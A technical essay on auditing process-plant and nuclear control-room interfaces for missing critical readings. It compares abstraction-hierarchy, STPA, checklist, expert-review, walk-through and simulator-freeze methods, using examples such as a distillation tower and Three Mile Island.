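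Interviews about past events are probably the best protection against a wrong procedure. In the *critical decision method*, the interviewer asks an experienced person to describe a difficult incident and draws up a timeline. The interviewer then goes back over each decision with them, asking what they noticed, what else they considered and what would have changed their mind. If an operator says she realised the tower was filling because a pump sounded different, the analyst should add a row for whatever the sound indicated. Memory and hindsight can distort such accounts, so the analyst should check them against the logs.

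When a company replaces old equipment, the NRC asks it to find out how people actually used the old system, including in ways its designers never intended, and to record a discrepancy if the new system can't support those uses. For example, an operator may have learned to judge a flow from the position of a valve handle, and would lose that information when a screen replaced the handle.

Interviews might have identified the missing variable before Three Mile Island. An interviewer could have asked the Davis-Besse crew what they had needed to know during their 1977 incident, then added the amount of water around the core to the table, even though no procedure mentioned it. But this only works if the next accident resembles an earlier incident.

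## Finding omissions from the plant's functions and hazards

Task analysis can miss a variable that no procedure mentions, such as the water level in the reactor vessel at Three Mile Island. An analyst can avoid depending on foreseen tasks by using the *abstraction hierarchy*, which starts from what the plant does physically, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the accidents its owners want to prevent.

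### Relations that hold until something breaks

The abstraction hierarchy came out of an industrial safety research programme that began in the 1960s at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. Researchers there reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) reports that the operators' errors arose in unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. In ordinary conditions, experienced operators could often make up for a poor interface.

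To work out what operators need, Vicente and Rasmussen start from *constraints*, relations between variables that hold whenever the plant is working properly. In a tower running steadily, for example, as much liquid leaves as enters. A leak, a sticking outlet valve or a wrongly connected pipe breaks this relation between feed and products, so the operator can see that something is wrong without having heard of any of these faults. After Three Mile Island, designers tended instead to choose a set of accidents and work out what operators would need to diagnose each one. Vicente and Rasmussen object that this can't, by definition, cover an accident nobody chose.

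An operator can see that a relation has broken only if the display shows every variable in it. For example, a feed reading can't reveal an imbalance if the product flow is missing. Nobody knows beforehand which relation will break, so Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the interface has to represent all the constraints that matter to the plant's goals.

### Five levels of description

Rasmussen sorted the constraints into levels, each of which describes the whole plant in different terms. The number of levels can vary, but he found five useful for process plants. An auditor can turn them into a checklist. Here it is for the distillation tower from the task analysis, which is 40 metres tall and has a floor area of 10 square metres:

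| Level | Question for the auditor | What the tower's interface should show |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What is the plant for, and what must never happen in it? | Output and purity of the products; distance from the liquid to the top |
| Abstract function | How much mass and energy enters, leaves and builds up? | Total liquid in the tower; net inflow; heat supplied minus heat removed |
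| Generalised function | Which processes produce those flows? | Rates of feeding, boiling, condensing and draining |
| Physical function | What is each piece of equipment doing, and what is it capable of? | Valve positions; state of pumps and heater; maximum flows |
| Physical form | Where is the equipment, and what does it look like? | Heights of the level tappings; routes of the pipes |

Moving down a level explains how the plant does something, and moving up explains why. An operator who sees liquid building up can check the draining process and then the outlet valve, ignoring equipment that isn't involved in draining.

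A screen copied from the piping diagram covers the bottom two levels fairly well, and some of its flow readings belong to the middle one. It usually leaves out the abstract function level, which contains the mass and energy balances. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, say that older control-room interfaces typically contained all the necessary data, but not in a form that made the balances stand out. An auditor who checked only whether each instrument appeared on the screen would have passed these interfaces.

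The energy balance is easy to neglect because operators seldom think of heat as a check on level. Suppose that the feed has stopped, the liquid hasn't started to boil, and the heater supplies 1.5 megawatts more than the tower loses. The temperature T then rises at

dT/dt = (Q_in − Q_out) / (Mc)

where Q_in and Q_out are the heat supplied and lost per second, M is the mass of liquid, and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, about 2.5 kilojoules for oil. At the working level of 1.5 metres, the tower holds about 10.5 tonnes of oil and warms by roughly 206°C an hour. If the liquid is really 10 metres deep but a faulty transmitter still reads 1.5, there are 70 tonnes of it and the temperature rises by only 31°C an hour. The level reading is the same in both cases, but a thermometer and a heat meter would show the difference. The estimate is rough, since the liquid may be hotter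 at the bottom than at the top, but the auditor only needs it to be good enough to contradict a reading that is wrong by a factor of six.

The auditor lists every term in each balance and notes whether a sensor measures it, the computer calculates it from other readings, or it is unavailable. A term that the computer calculates by rearranging the same balance needs a warning mark, because checking the balance with that term can't reveal a faulty sensor.

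At Three Mile Island, the abstract function would have included the mass of water in the reactor circuit. The crew usually judged that mass from the pressurizer level, but this method had stopped working. Vicente and Rasmussen call this a *procedural trap*, in which operators follow their usual rule but it no longer works. They wanted the display to show directly that the water had reached boiling conditions. They approved of a design that plots the plant's steam cycle on axes of temperature and entropy, although O'Hara and colleagues found that displays of this kind become hard to read when a sensor fails.

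### How a missing item disappears from people's thinking

Vicente and Rasmussen collect evidence that trained operators won't always think of mass balances when necessary, even though they know about them. In a study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people estimated the probabilities of different failures from a diagram of possible causes. When the researchers left some causes off the diagram, people tended to ignore them. Telling people to consider causes that weren't shown reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and technical experts did no better than novices.

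In a study of management decisions, people given an incomplete diagram did worse than people given none, apparently because they took the diagram for the whole problem. Erik Hollnagel found that control engineers running a simulated plant often treated it as if it were physically arranged the way the screen suggested. When displays don't show how two parts of a plant affect each other, operators tend to treat them as independent, especially if the parts are far apart.

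The first two studies are indirect evidence because they used diagrams of causes, not control-room screens. They still suggest that leaving something out can be worse than leaving a visible blank, because a tidy page gives people the impression that they have seen everything.

### From the list to the picture

*Ecological interface design* (EID) is the design method that Vicente and Rasmussen built on the hierarchy. The designer uses the hierarchy to decide what to show, then draws it so that operators can see the state of each constraint instead of calculating it. EID has three principles. Operators should be able to act directly on objects on the screen, each constraint should have one consistent visual cue, and the display should show the levels of the hierarchy so that an operator facing something new has a model of the plant to reason with.

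Vicente and Rasmussen argue for drawing relationships on the display rather than leaving operators to calculate them. They cite an old experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got exactly the right answer by arithmetic, but the standard deviation of the arithmetic answers was over ten times larger. An operator who judges an imbalance from the slope of a line connecting inflow and outflow will rarely read it exactly, but is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten, as someone subtracting the two numbers might be after a slip. Vicente and Rasmussen warn against generalising too far from such results.

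### What happened when operators tried it

Much of the early evidence comes from DURESS, a small simulated plant in which pumps and valves feed two heated reservoirs. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* followed people who ran a version of it for six months, using either an ecological display or a conventional one based on the piping diagram. They started the plant up, tuned it, shut it down and dealt with both routine and non-routine faults. Six months is unusually long for a laboratory study, and it made the comparison fairer to the conventional display than a short study would, because people had time to learn it. Across several laboratory studies, people with ecological displays detected faults faster, diagnosed their causes more accurately and responded more effectively.

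However, DURESS has far fewer parts than a refinery. *Ecological Interface Design for Petrochemical Process Control* (Jamieson, 2007) applied the method to a petrochemical process. *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) describes Jamieson's experiment as the most representative of industry up to then, because it used licensed operators and a full-process simulator. The paper reports that the experiment confirmed many of the laboratory findings.

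Lau and colleagues then ran an experiment at Halden in Norway, on a simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear reactor. They recruited six crews from the plant that the simulator copies, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side, so only the turbine operators' results counted. The researchers compared the ecological displays with two sets based on plant diagrams: screen versions of the plant's original wall panels, and an improved set that added some graphics and small trend charts.

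Each crew trained for about seven hours and ran six scenarios, one for each combination of display and type of event. The plant's procedures covered the disturbance in only half of the scenarios. Experts had written down the ideal responses in advance, and an observer awarded points for each. The researchers scored the periods before and after the first alarm separately and adjusted the scores for workload.

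Overall, the type of display made no significant difference (p = 0.41). The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in the scenarios that procedures didn't cover, and only before the first alarm. The interaction between display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12 percent of the variance. The theory had also predicted an advantage after the alarm, when the operators were solving the problem, but the researchers didn't find one.

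This result is encouraging for an auditor, because a missing balance prevents operators from noticing an unforeseen problem before an alarm sounds. But it rests on six short runs with each display, and some of the researchers had designed the ecological displays. Those displays also differed from the others in both content and graphics, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from adding missing information.

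Burns, Jamieson and colleagues reported the same crews' *situation awareness*, meaning how well they understood what was happening in the plant. The ecological displays helped only in events the plant wasn't designed for, where the crews had no procedure to rely on. Both sets of results come from the same six crews, so they aren't independent confirmations.

### The right display with too few sensors

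In Reising and Sanderson's pasteurizer experiment, the ecological screen lost its advantage when the computer had to calculate some of the readings. It did worse than the piping-style screen with the same minimal sensors, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the evidence that it was no better is stronger than the evidence that it was worse.

*The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators* (Reising, 1999) reports mixed results from the wider project. Sensor failures didn't harm steady control with either interface. Higher-level information seemed to help with diagnosis when dedicated sensors supplied it. When the computer derived it from sensors elsewhere in the process, people still detected faults and reasoned about them better than with the piping-style screen, but their final diagnoses were less accurate. Averaged over all conditions,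 neither interface was better for diagnosis or control. Reising suggested that designers should also analyse what operators do, which the hierarchy leaves out.

As part of the same project, *Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* used the hierarchy to find missing sensors, including cases where a critical variable is unreliable or can't be measured. An auditor can look for these gaps by tracing each term in a balance down to the instruments that supply it. If the tower's net inflow depends on one product meter that often clogs, the display of net inflow will fail whenever the meter does. A rank test would show that the remaining sensors can't replace that meter, and the hierarchy would show which of the plant's purposes the failure affects.

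*Work Domain Analysis of a Pasteurization Plant* also notes that building a thorough hierarchy for a complex system is a large task, and that very few detailed examples were in print at the time. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed uses of the framework since 1992 and found that designers hadn't applied it uniformly. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* discusses usability concerns and misconceptions that had built up over 25 years. Two experts describing the same tower may disagree about what belongs at each level, and if both leave out a balance, it will be missing from the checklist too.

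The shortage of realistic tests is a more serious problem. *Ecological Interface Design for the Condenser Subsystems of a Boiling Water Reactor* (Lau and Jamieson) described evidence of benefits in industrial settings as "in short supply", and *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (Lau and colleagues, 2008) said the scarcity was holding back adoption in the nuclear industry. The Halden experiment helped a little, but it was a simulation, and the crews knew that something was about to go wrong. The case for using the hierarchy as an audit checklist is stronger than the case for redrawing every screen in the ecological style, because the checklist depends mainly on the physics of the plant.

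### Controllers and their process models

Vicente and Rasmussen borrow from control theory the principle that every good controller must contain a model of the system it controls. Nancy Leveson built STPA around the same principle. Its basic unit is a *control loop*, in which a controller takes a *control action*, such as opening a valve, that changes the process. Sensors return feedback, which the controller uses to update its *process model*, or picture of the system, and choose its next action. If that model is wrong, the controller can do something dangerous even when every component works as specified.

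The analyst starts from a design, not from an accident as in CAST, and works through four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, their actions and the feedback each one receives.
3. For each action, find the conditions that would make it unsafe.
4. Work out how the controller could come to take the action in those conditions.

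In the third step, the analyst considers four ways an action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to take it when needed; take it when it is dangerous; take it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Leveson calls these *unsafe control actions*.

An audit finds missing feedback in the fourth step. The analyst lists the variables that the controller's process model must contain to avoid the unsafe action, then asks which feedback updates each one, how that feedback could be wrong or late, and whether the controller would notice.

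### Feeding a tower with its outlet shut

In the earlier distillation tower example, the controller is the control-room operator, the loss is death or injury, and the hazard is liquid rising above the height the tower can safely hold. The action to examine is feeding the tower at 100 cubic metres an hour.

A rule against feeding the tower with its outlet shut would make startup impossible, because the operator has to fill the bottom first. Feeding is unsafe only in combination with other conditions:

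| | Liquid below the working level | Liquid above the working level |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet open and draining | Safe | Safe if outflow keeps up with feed |
| Outlet shut or blocked | Safe for a limited time | Unsafe if it continues |

The unsafe control action is therefore "the operator keeps feeding the tower while the outlet is shut or blocked and the liquid is above its working level". To avoid it, the operator has to know the liquid level, whether liquid is leaving and whether the feed is on. If an automatic controller normally opens the outlet as the level rises, but the operator can switch it to manual, the operator also has to know whether the valve is in automatic or manual.

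| Variable in the operator's process model | Feedback that updates it | How the feedback can fail | Feedback to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid level | Transmitter covering the lowest 3 m | Stays at 100 percent above 3 m | A transmitter covering the full height |
| Whether liquid is leaving | The command sent to the outlet valve | The valve sticks, or something blocks the pipe | Valve position and a flow meter after the valve |
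| Whether liquid is building up | None; feed and products are on separate pages | Nobody does the subtraction | Net inflow, with an alarm if it persists |
| Who controls the outlet | A small "manual" label on another page | A new shift assumes the controller is on automatic | The mode, beside the level |

The analyst can then set deadlines. With the outlet shut, the liquid passes the top of the transmitter's range nine minutes after leaving the working level and reaches the top of the tower three hours and 42 minutes after that. During that second period, the operator can't tell from the level reading that anything is changing.

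The task analysis had already found the transmitter's short range and the missing balance. The stand-in reading for the valve and the missing controller mode are new findings. The startup procedure assumes that a valve told to open has opened and that everyone knows whether the controller is on automatic, so the person listing its steps has little reason to question either assumption.

The analyst repeats the exercise for the other controllers. The automatic level controller also has a process model, which may contain only one number, and that number comes from the same short transmitter. A colleague outside who opens valves by hand may learn what the control room staff intend only by radio. A diagram of Buncefield would have shown the receiving supervisor and the sender of the petrol as separate controllers, with almost no information about changes in flow passing between them.

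### STPA and the older hazard methods

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), one of the methods engineers already had for finding hazards, the analyst lists how each component can fail and what would follow. An FMEA of the tower would include a stuck outlet valve and a dead transmitter. It could easily miss the transmitter's short range, because an instrument that reads 100 percent when the liquid is above its upper tapping hasn't failed.

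*Hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) comes closer. A team goes through the plant's pipes and vessels with guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse", and discusses what could cause each deviation. "More level" in the tower would lead the team straight to overfilling. They would then list the safeguards, and might write down "operator responds to level reading" without checking whether the reading still changes above three metres. A careful team would check, but STPA has the advantage of requiring a check of what the operator can know, rather than relying on somebody to think of it.

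Published claims for STPA go further. Leveson's 2011 book describes an analysis of the U.S. missile defence system that found so many ways to launch an interceptor by accident that testing and deployment were delayed by six months. She has also reported a comparison run by EPRI, in which experts applied several methods to a nuclear plant design and only STPA found the scenario behind a real incident. Both accounts come from Leveson, who invented the method. The EPRI comparison is better evidence than the missile case because it compared STPA with other methods, but a single incident can't establish how often STPA would outperform them. A convincing trial would give independent teams the same time and the same plants, and score their lists against incidents that none of them knew about.

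The results also depend on the analyst. If the analyst misses a hazard in the first step, later steps may not catch it. For example, an analyst who thought only of overfilling the tower might never ask what an operator needs to know to keep the heater from running dry. Writing down the assumptions behind the diagram at least lets someone else challenge them.

The output also grows quickly. Six actions, four ways for each to be unsafe and three true-or-false conditions give 6 × 4 × 2³ = 192 combinations. With 50 actions and five conditions, there are 6,400. Analysts can rule out many of these quickly, but the remaining list may still be too long for a plant to act on within one budget.

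STPA doesn't rank the list, because it doesn't estimate probabilities. Its defenders reasonably argue that nobody has good figures for how often an operator will misunderstand a valve or a program will act on a false reading. But a plant with money for three new instruments still has to choose among thirty. An auditor could sort the missing feedback by the severity of the loss, the time left to act and whether any other reading would reveal the problem, much as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts discrepancies by their effect on safety. On those criteria, the full-height transmitter and the net inflow come first for the tower.

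### What each method is likely to miss

An analyst applying the abstraction hierarchy to Three Mile Island would have listed the mass of water around the core without having to imagine a stuck relief valve. With STPA, the analyst could have identified the same variable by starting from the hazard of an uncovered core, and would then have had to ask which feedback indicated it.

The MCAS program on the 737 MAX is a harder case for the hierarchy, which describes the system under control but not the people and programs that control it. A description of the aircraft would include lift, drag and the position of the tail, but might not include which program is moving the trim. An STPA diagram would have shown MCAS as a controller alongside the pilots. The analyst would have seen that MCAS's process model relied on one vane, and that the pilots had no specific feedback about when MCAS was acting.

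The hierarchy also leaves out timing. A mass balance has the same terms whether the tower will overflow in ten minutes or ten hours. Van Paassen and colleagues met this problem with aircraft displays. They had to include the few seconds an aircraft takes to start climbing in a display that helps pilots avoid hitting the ground, though those seconds don't matter on a display for planning the whole flight. They found it useful to organise the analysis by time span. An auditor can similarly add a deadline to each line of the checklist.

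At Chernobyl, either method would have depended on what the analyst knew about the reactor. STPA would have required the analyst to ask when pressing the emergency button could be dangerous, which few people would think to ask unprompted. The correct answer was "when the reactivity margin is very low", and the missing feedback was a reading of that margin within seconds instead of minutes. But an analyst who didn't know about the graphite sections of the control rods would have answered "never" and moved on to the next action.

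STPA also helps the analyst less with a hazard that nobody has named. An analyst filling in the hierarchy would include the tower's heat balance simply because the tower has a heater, whereas an STPA analyst would include it only after connecting heat to a listed hazard.

The methods aren't hard to combine, because each produces a list of information that the interface should provide. In *Integrating Task- and Work Domain-Based Work Analyses in Ecological Interface Design*, Jamieson, Miller and colleagues (2007) merged the requirements from a task analysis and a functional analysis in one display for a petrochemical process. An auditor short of time could write out the mass and energy balances for the whole unit, which takes a few days, and use STPA only for the few actions that could cause the worst accidents.

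## Finding omissions by reviewing and testing the interface

Many reviewers work without a list of requirements and just write down the faults they see on the screens. This works for a misplaced label but much less well for a missing reading.

### Why people overlook what is missing

Vicente and Rasmussen cited evidence on incomplete diagrams, some of which comes from an experiment about a car that won't start. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches. Some people saw the full version, which had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Others saw a pruned version that lacked three of the six named branches.

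In the experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. The instructions warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. The 93 students who saw the full tree put a total of 39 percent of failures under the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 8 percent under "other". The 29 students who saw a tree without those three branches should therefore have put 47 percent under "other", but they put only 14 percent there.

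A rise from 8 to 14 percent looks like partial awareness of the gap, but most of it is arithmetic, because the answers had to add up to 100. Somebody who forgot the missing branches completely, and scaled up the rest in proportion, would have given 13 percent. The same calculation works for the other groups:

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" if they forgot the missing branches | "Other" as they estimated it | "Other" if they allowed for everything missing |
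|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 13% | 14% | 47% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 17% | 23% | 61% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 10% | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, made about a third of the adjustment needed to account fully for the missing branches, while students given the same tree made almost none. Experience may have helped, although Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. With 16 mechanics on the pruned tree and 13 on the full one, the difference could be chance. But a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate and less biased, though they still didn't adjust completely. An experienced reviewer is therefore probably worth having, but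 will still overlook things.

The original team repeated the experiment and got the same result. They also found that people with a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail to start. If displays have a similar effect, an incomplete one could make operators less worried about trouble in general, as well as about the fault it leaves out.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations by varying how credible the cover story was and by separately observing which causes people could think of. Each explanation would call for a different remedy in an audit:

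- Availability: causes that aren't on the page are harder to bring to mind. The auditor should list them before seeing the page.
- Ambiguity: people remember the missing causes but file them elsewhere, for instance by counting a faulty starter motor as a battery problem. The auditor should define each quantity precisely, so that "outlet open" can't mean both the command and the position.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. The auditor should tell reviewers that the display may be incomplete.

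The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is the support for a description, roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when someone reads it. A broad description such as "other problems" usually has less support than the separate problems it covers have when somebody names them one by one. Fischhoff and colleagues had found something similar, since a branch seemed more important when they split it in two.

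An auditor can use this effect by replacing "Is anything missing?" with "Can the operator see the valve's position?" and "Can the operator see the net inflow?" However, a hazard split across ten lines of an audit form will seem more serious than an equally bad one with a single line, so the number of lines is a poor guide to what to repair first.

### What a checklist can catch

Reviewers often compare the screens with published guidelines. *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, January 2026) is the fourth revision of NUREG-0700, the U.S. nuclear regulator's guidelines. It has 15 sections. Some cover the building blocks of any interface, such as displays and menus. Others cover the workplace or whole systems, such as alarms, computer-based procedures and automation. The revision adds a section on how well all these parts work together for a crew,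 including displays that several people share.

The NRC writes such guidelines in four steps: it finds out what reviewers need, develops the guidance from evidence, has it peer-reviewed, and publishes it. The evidence can include experiments, existing standards and records of real failures. This process can take years. According to the NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, published in December 2025, the research on failed instruments existed as a draft in 2010, but the resulting guidelines entered NUREG-0700 only in 2020. A reviewer who relies on guidelines alone may therefore be about a decade behind the evidence.

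Other industries have their own documents. Under ISA-101, an American standard for process plants, companies write a display philosophy and a style guide, and manage their screens from design through later changes. EEMUA 201 is a British industry guide to control rooms and their displays. ISO 11064, the international standard for control centres, covers topics from room layout to screens, and its design process includes an analysis of functions and tasks. A company that follows the whole process will have a list of requirements to check the screens against, which a reviewer who uses only the display rules will lack.

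The weakness of a purely visual checklist is a matter of logic. Most of its items have the form

for every element x on the screen, x has property P

where P might be "has units" or "is legible from the operator's chair". Removing an element can never make such a statement false. If the distillation tower's page passes with a feed reading and a product reading, it also passes with only one of them. An empty screen passes every item.

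A check for completeness has a different form:

for every requirement r on the list, some element x on the screen supplies r

This can fail when a reading disappears, but only if somebody put the reading on the list.

Some omissions do leave a trace on the screen, and a good checklist can find those. Here are some possible items for the tower, whose level transmitter covers three of its 40 metres:

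| Checklist item | Result for the tower | Omission it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Every reading has units | Pass | None |
| Only alarms use red | Pass | None |
| Every valve symbol shows the measured position | Fail | The stand-in reading for the outlet valve |
| Every level reading shows the height it covers | Fail | The level above three metres |
| Every reading shows its age if it stops updating | Fail | Out-of-date values |

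So a checklist works reasonably well for finding stand-in readings and values that are off scale or out of date, but poorly for finding quantities that the plant never measures, that no page shows, or that operators have to calculate from several pages. The missing flow balance is one of these calculated quantities, and nothing in the table would reveal that it is missing.

Guidelines can also list required content. For example, the display of main safety readings that the NRC required after Three Mile Island had to cover five functions: reactivity, core cooling, the integrity of the coolant circuit, radioactivity and the condition of the containment. NUREG-0700 has a section on this display. A reviewer can check whether any of the five functions is missing without doing a new task analysis. For everything else, the NRC relies on task support verification, a separate step that compares the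 interface with the requirements of each task.

### How far expert reviewers agree

An expert can notice omissions that a checklist doesn't cover. Someone who has worked on other distillation towers may notice that the page doesn't show net inflow, but a different expert may miss this.

Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The Evaluator Effect*, reviewed 11 studies in which several people had evaluated the same system with the same method. The methods were cognitive walkthrough (checking each step of a task for places where a user would go wrong), heuristic evaluation (judging the interface against a few broad principles) and watching users think aloud. For each pair of evaluators, they divided the number of problems that both had found by the number that at least one had found:

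agreement = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the two sets of problems. If one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four are the same, the agreement is 4/14, or 29 percent. The average agreement ranged from 5 to 65 percent across the studies. Experienced evaluators disagreed as well as novices, and evaluators disagreed about severe problems as well as trivial ones.

Hertzum and Jacobsen blamed disagreement between reviewers on vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. An audit for missing variables can avoid some of this vagueness, because "the operator can't see the level above three metres" is either true or false. Reviewers can still disagree about whether the operator needs that level, so it helps to agree on the tasks and hazards first. The studies mostly concerned ordinary software, so their percentages may not apply to control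 rooms.

The usual response is to employ more reviewers. If each has a probability p of finding a given fault and they work independently, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of finding the fault (p = 0.3), five reviewers will find it 83 percent of the time. If a missing reading is hard to notice and p is only 0.05, five reviewers will find it 23 percent of the time, and reaching 80 percent would take 32 reviewers. Even these figures are optimistic, because reviewers who look at the same tidy page are likely to overlook the same thing. Giving two reviewers a list seems better than adding 27 reviewers without one.

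### Walking through a scenario with operators

In a walk-through, the reviewer takes an operator through a scenario step by step, using the real screens or pictures of them. This doesn't require building a simulator, and the operator knows things about the plant that the reviewer doesn't.

It is better to describe the situation with the screens off, ask what the operator would want to know, and write down the answer before turning the screens on. An operator who is first shown the startup page and asked whether it is adequate may overlook what is missing, much like a student given a pruned fault tree. For the tower, the reviewer might say that feed has been running for two hours and ask what could go wrong. An operator who says "I'd want to know that it's actually draining" has identified a requirement. The reviewer can then time how long the operator takes to find that information and note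 every page opened.

Walk-throughs are good for revealing how pages relate to each other and which informal sources of information operators use, such as a colleague who always telephones before changing a flow. They are less useful for finding timing problems, because the scenario pauses while people talk. Operators who know a reviewer is listening may also describe the official procedure and leave out the shortcuts they take.

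### Testing whole crews

In a full-scenario validation, crews run a realistic simulator with the finished interface, procedures and staffing. The testers decide beforehand what counts as success, such as cutting the feed before the liquid reaches a given height. They record the crew's actions and the state of the simulated plant. Unlike a paper review, the test shows whether the crew can get and use the information under time pressure.

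The simulator must meet two requirements that are easy to neglect. First, the simulated process must be able to go outside the instruments' range when something goes wrong. If the programmer assumed that liquid never rises above three metres, no crew can overfill the simulated tower, however bad the display is. Second, the simulated instruments must have the same faults and limits as the real ones. If the level display used the simulator's true value, it would show 21 metres, which the transmitter on the real tower can't measure.

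With so few crews, a pass is rather weak evidence. If one crew in five would miss the overfilling because the balance isn't displayed, all six crews would still succeed 26 percent of the time. A crew can also succeed because one member happens to do the subtraction by hand, so testers should ask successful crews how they knew the tower was filling. If someone had to calculate it, the balance is still missing from the display.

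When a crew fails a test, they may have lacked the reading, overlooked it, misunderstood it, or understood it and still chosen the wrong action. The outcome is the same in all four cases, so testers need some way to find out what the crew knew during the test.

### Freezing the simulation

The American engineer Mica Endsley developed a method for this in the 1980s, originally for fighter pilots. It is called SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, and works as follows:

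1. An analyst works out what people need to know to do the job, and turns this into questions.
2. Operators run a scenario on the simulator.
3. At a moment they can't predict, the tester stops the simulation and blanks the screens.
4. The operators answer questions about the current values, what they mean and what will happen next.
5. The tester compares the answers with the simulator's record of the true state.

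Suppose the tower's outlet is blocked and the simulation stops two hours after the liquid passed its working level of 1.5 metres. The level is now 21.5 metres and the transmitter reads 100 percent. The tester asks how high the liquid is, whether the total amount is rising, steady or falling, and how long the crew has before the tower is full. If most operators answer "three metres" and "steady", the tester learns more from those answers than from the eventual overflow.

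In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) tested whether stopping a scenario and relying on memory distort the results. Pilots could still answer five or six minutes after a stop, and the stops didn't measurably change their performance. This is reassuring, but Endsley was testing her own method, and a refinery operator watching a slow process may remember differently from a pilot in air combat.

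A wrong answer alone doesn't establish an omission. People have little reason to memorise a number they can look up in a second, so a good display may even produce worse answers when it goes blank. The simplest remedy is to turn the screens back on, with the simulation still stopped, and ask the question again:

| Screens off | Screens on | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Still wrong, or "I can't tell" | Missing variable, false reading, or poor training |
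| Wrong | Right, but too slow for the task | Information buried or split between pages |
| Wrong | Right at once | The operator hadn't looked or hadn't remembered |
| Right | "I can't tell" | The operator inferred it, guessed it, or remembered an earlier reading |

The tester can distinguish between the explanations in the top row by checking the display against the simulator's record. If the displayed value is wrong, the instrument is at fault. If the necessary readings were all available and the operator misinterpreted them, training may be the better remedy. If the displayed values were correct but a necessary reading was missing, the problem is an omission.

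Right answers can also mislead, because an operator in a normal startup can say "1.5 metres" without looking at anything, just from knowing where the level should be. The tester should therefore stop the simulation when the true value differs from the expected one. Operators can also guess correctly when a question offers a choice. If 12 operators guess between rising, steady and falling, about four will be right, but eight or more will be right only about one time in fifty.

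Once the tester has asked about net inflow, the crew will start watching it, so only the first stop gives a clean result for that quantity. The test will also miss the omitted variable if the analyst takes the questions from the labels on the screen, because it will then measure only how well operators know the displayed variables.

### Language models as reviewers

Because multimodal models can read screenshots, researchers have tried using them in place of expert reviewers, with very uneven results. *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation* (Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh, 2025) compared a model-based method with five experienced practitioners on two apps. The method found 73 percent of the usability problems in one app and 77 percent in the other, while the practitioners found 57 and 63 percent. The method was especially good at finding layout problems but had trouble with problems that involved more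 than one screen. This is worrying for an auditor because a missing flow balance usually involves more than one screen.

Guerino and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, got a much lower figure. They gave screenshots of a web system to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it found only 21.2 percent of the problems that human experts had found. It also reported 27 new problems and several false positives, some of them about things that weren't there. The two studies used different systems, prompts and ways of counting. Given the evaluator effect, low overlap with one group of experts also doesn't prove that the model was wrong. Newer models may well do better.

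Neither study measured how often a model notices a missing critical variable. An auditor could measure this by removing known readings from copies of some screens, leaving other copies intact, and counting how often the model catches a real omission and how often it reports a false one. Both rates matter because most requirements on a real interface are met. Suppose a list has 200 requirements, ten of which are missing from the screens, and a model catches 70 percent of the gaps but also flags 10 percent of the requirements that are met. It would report seven real omissions and 19 false ones. That is tolerable if an engineer can check 26 items in an afternoon, but finding the other three omissions would still require another method.

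A model given only the screenshot also lacks information about what the plant needs. It might be more useful earlier, when the auditor can give it the procedures, piping diagrams and hazard studies and ask for a list of information requirements. An engineer would have to check that list, but checking a proposed item is easier than thinking of it, and a model doesn't get bored with repetitive work.

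### An order for the audit

The fault-tree results are a good reason to keep the screens out of sight at the beginning. An auditor could combine the methods like this:

1. Write the list of requirements without looking at the interface. Take it from the mass and energy balances, the tasks, the most dangerous control actions, and interviews about past incidents. Two people should write separate lists and then merge them.
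2. Split broad entries into named quantities, each with a range, a precision and a deadline. "State of the tower" becomes level, net inflow, valve position and so on.
3. Run the observability test twice, for the control system and for the open page.
4. Compare the list with the live interface, item by item, and note which gaps need a new sensor and which need only a change to a page.
5. Apply the guidelines to the readings that are there, looking particularly for stand-ins, short ranges and old data.
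6. Walk operators through normal and abnormal scenarios, asking what they need before showing them the screens.
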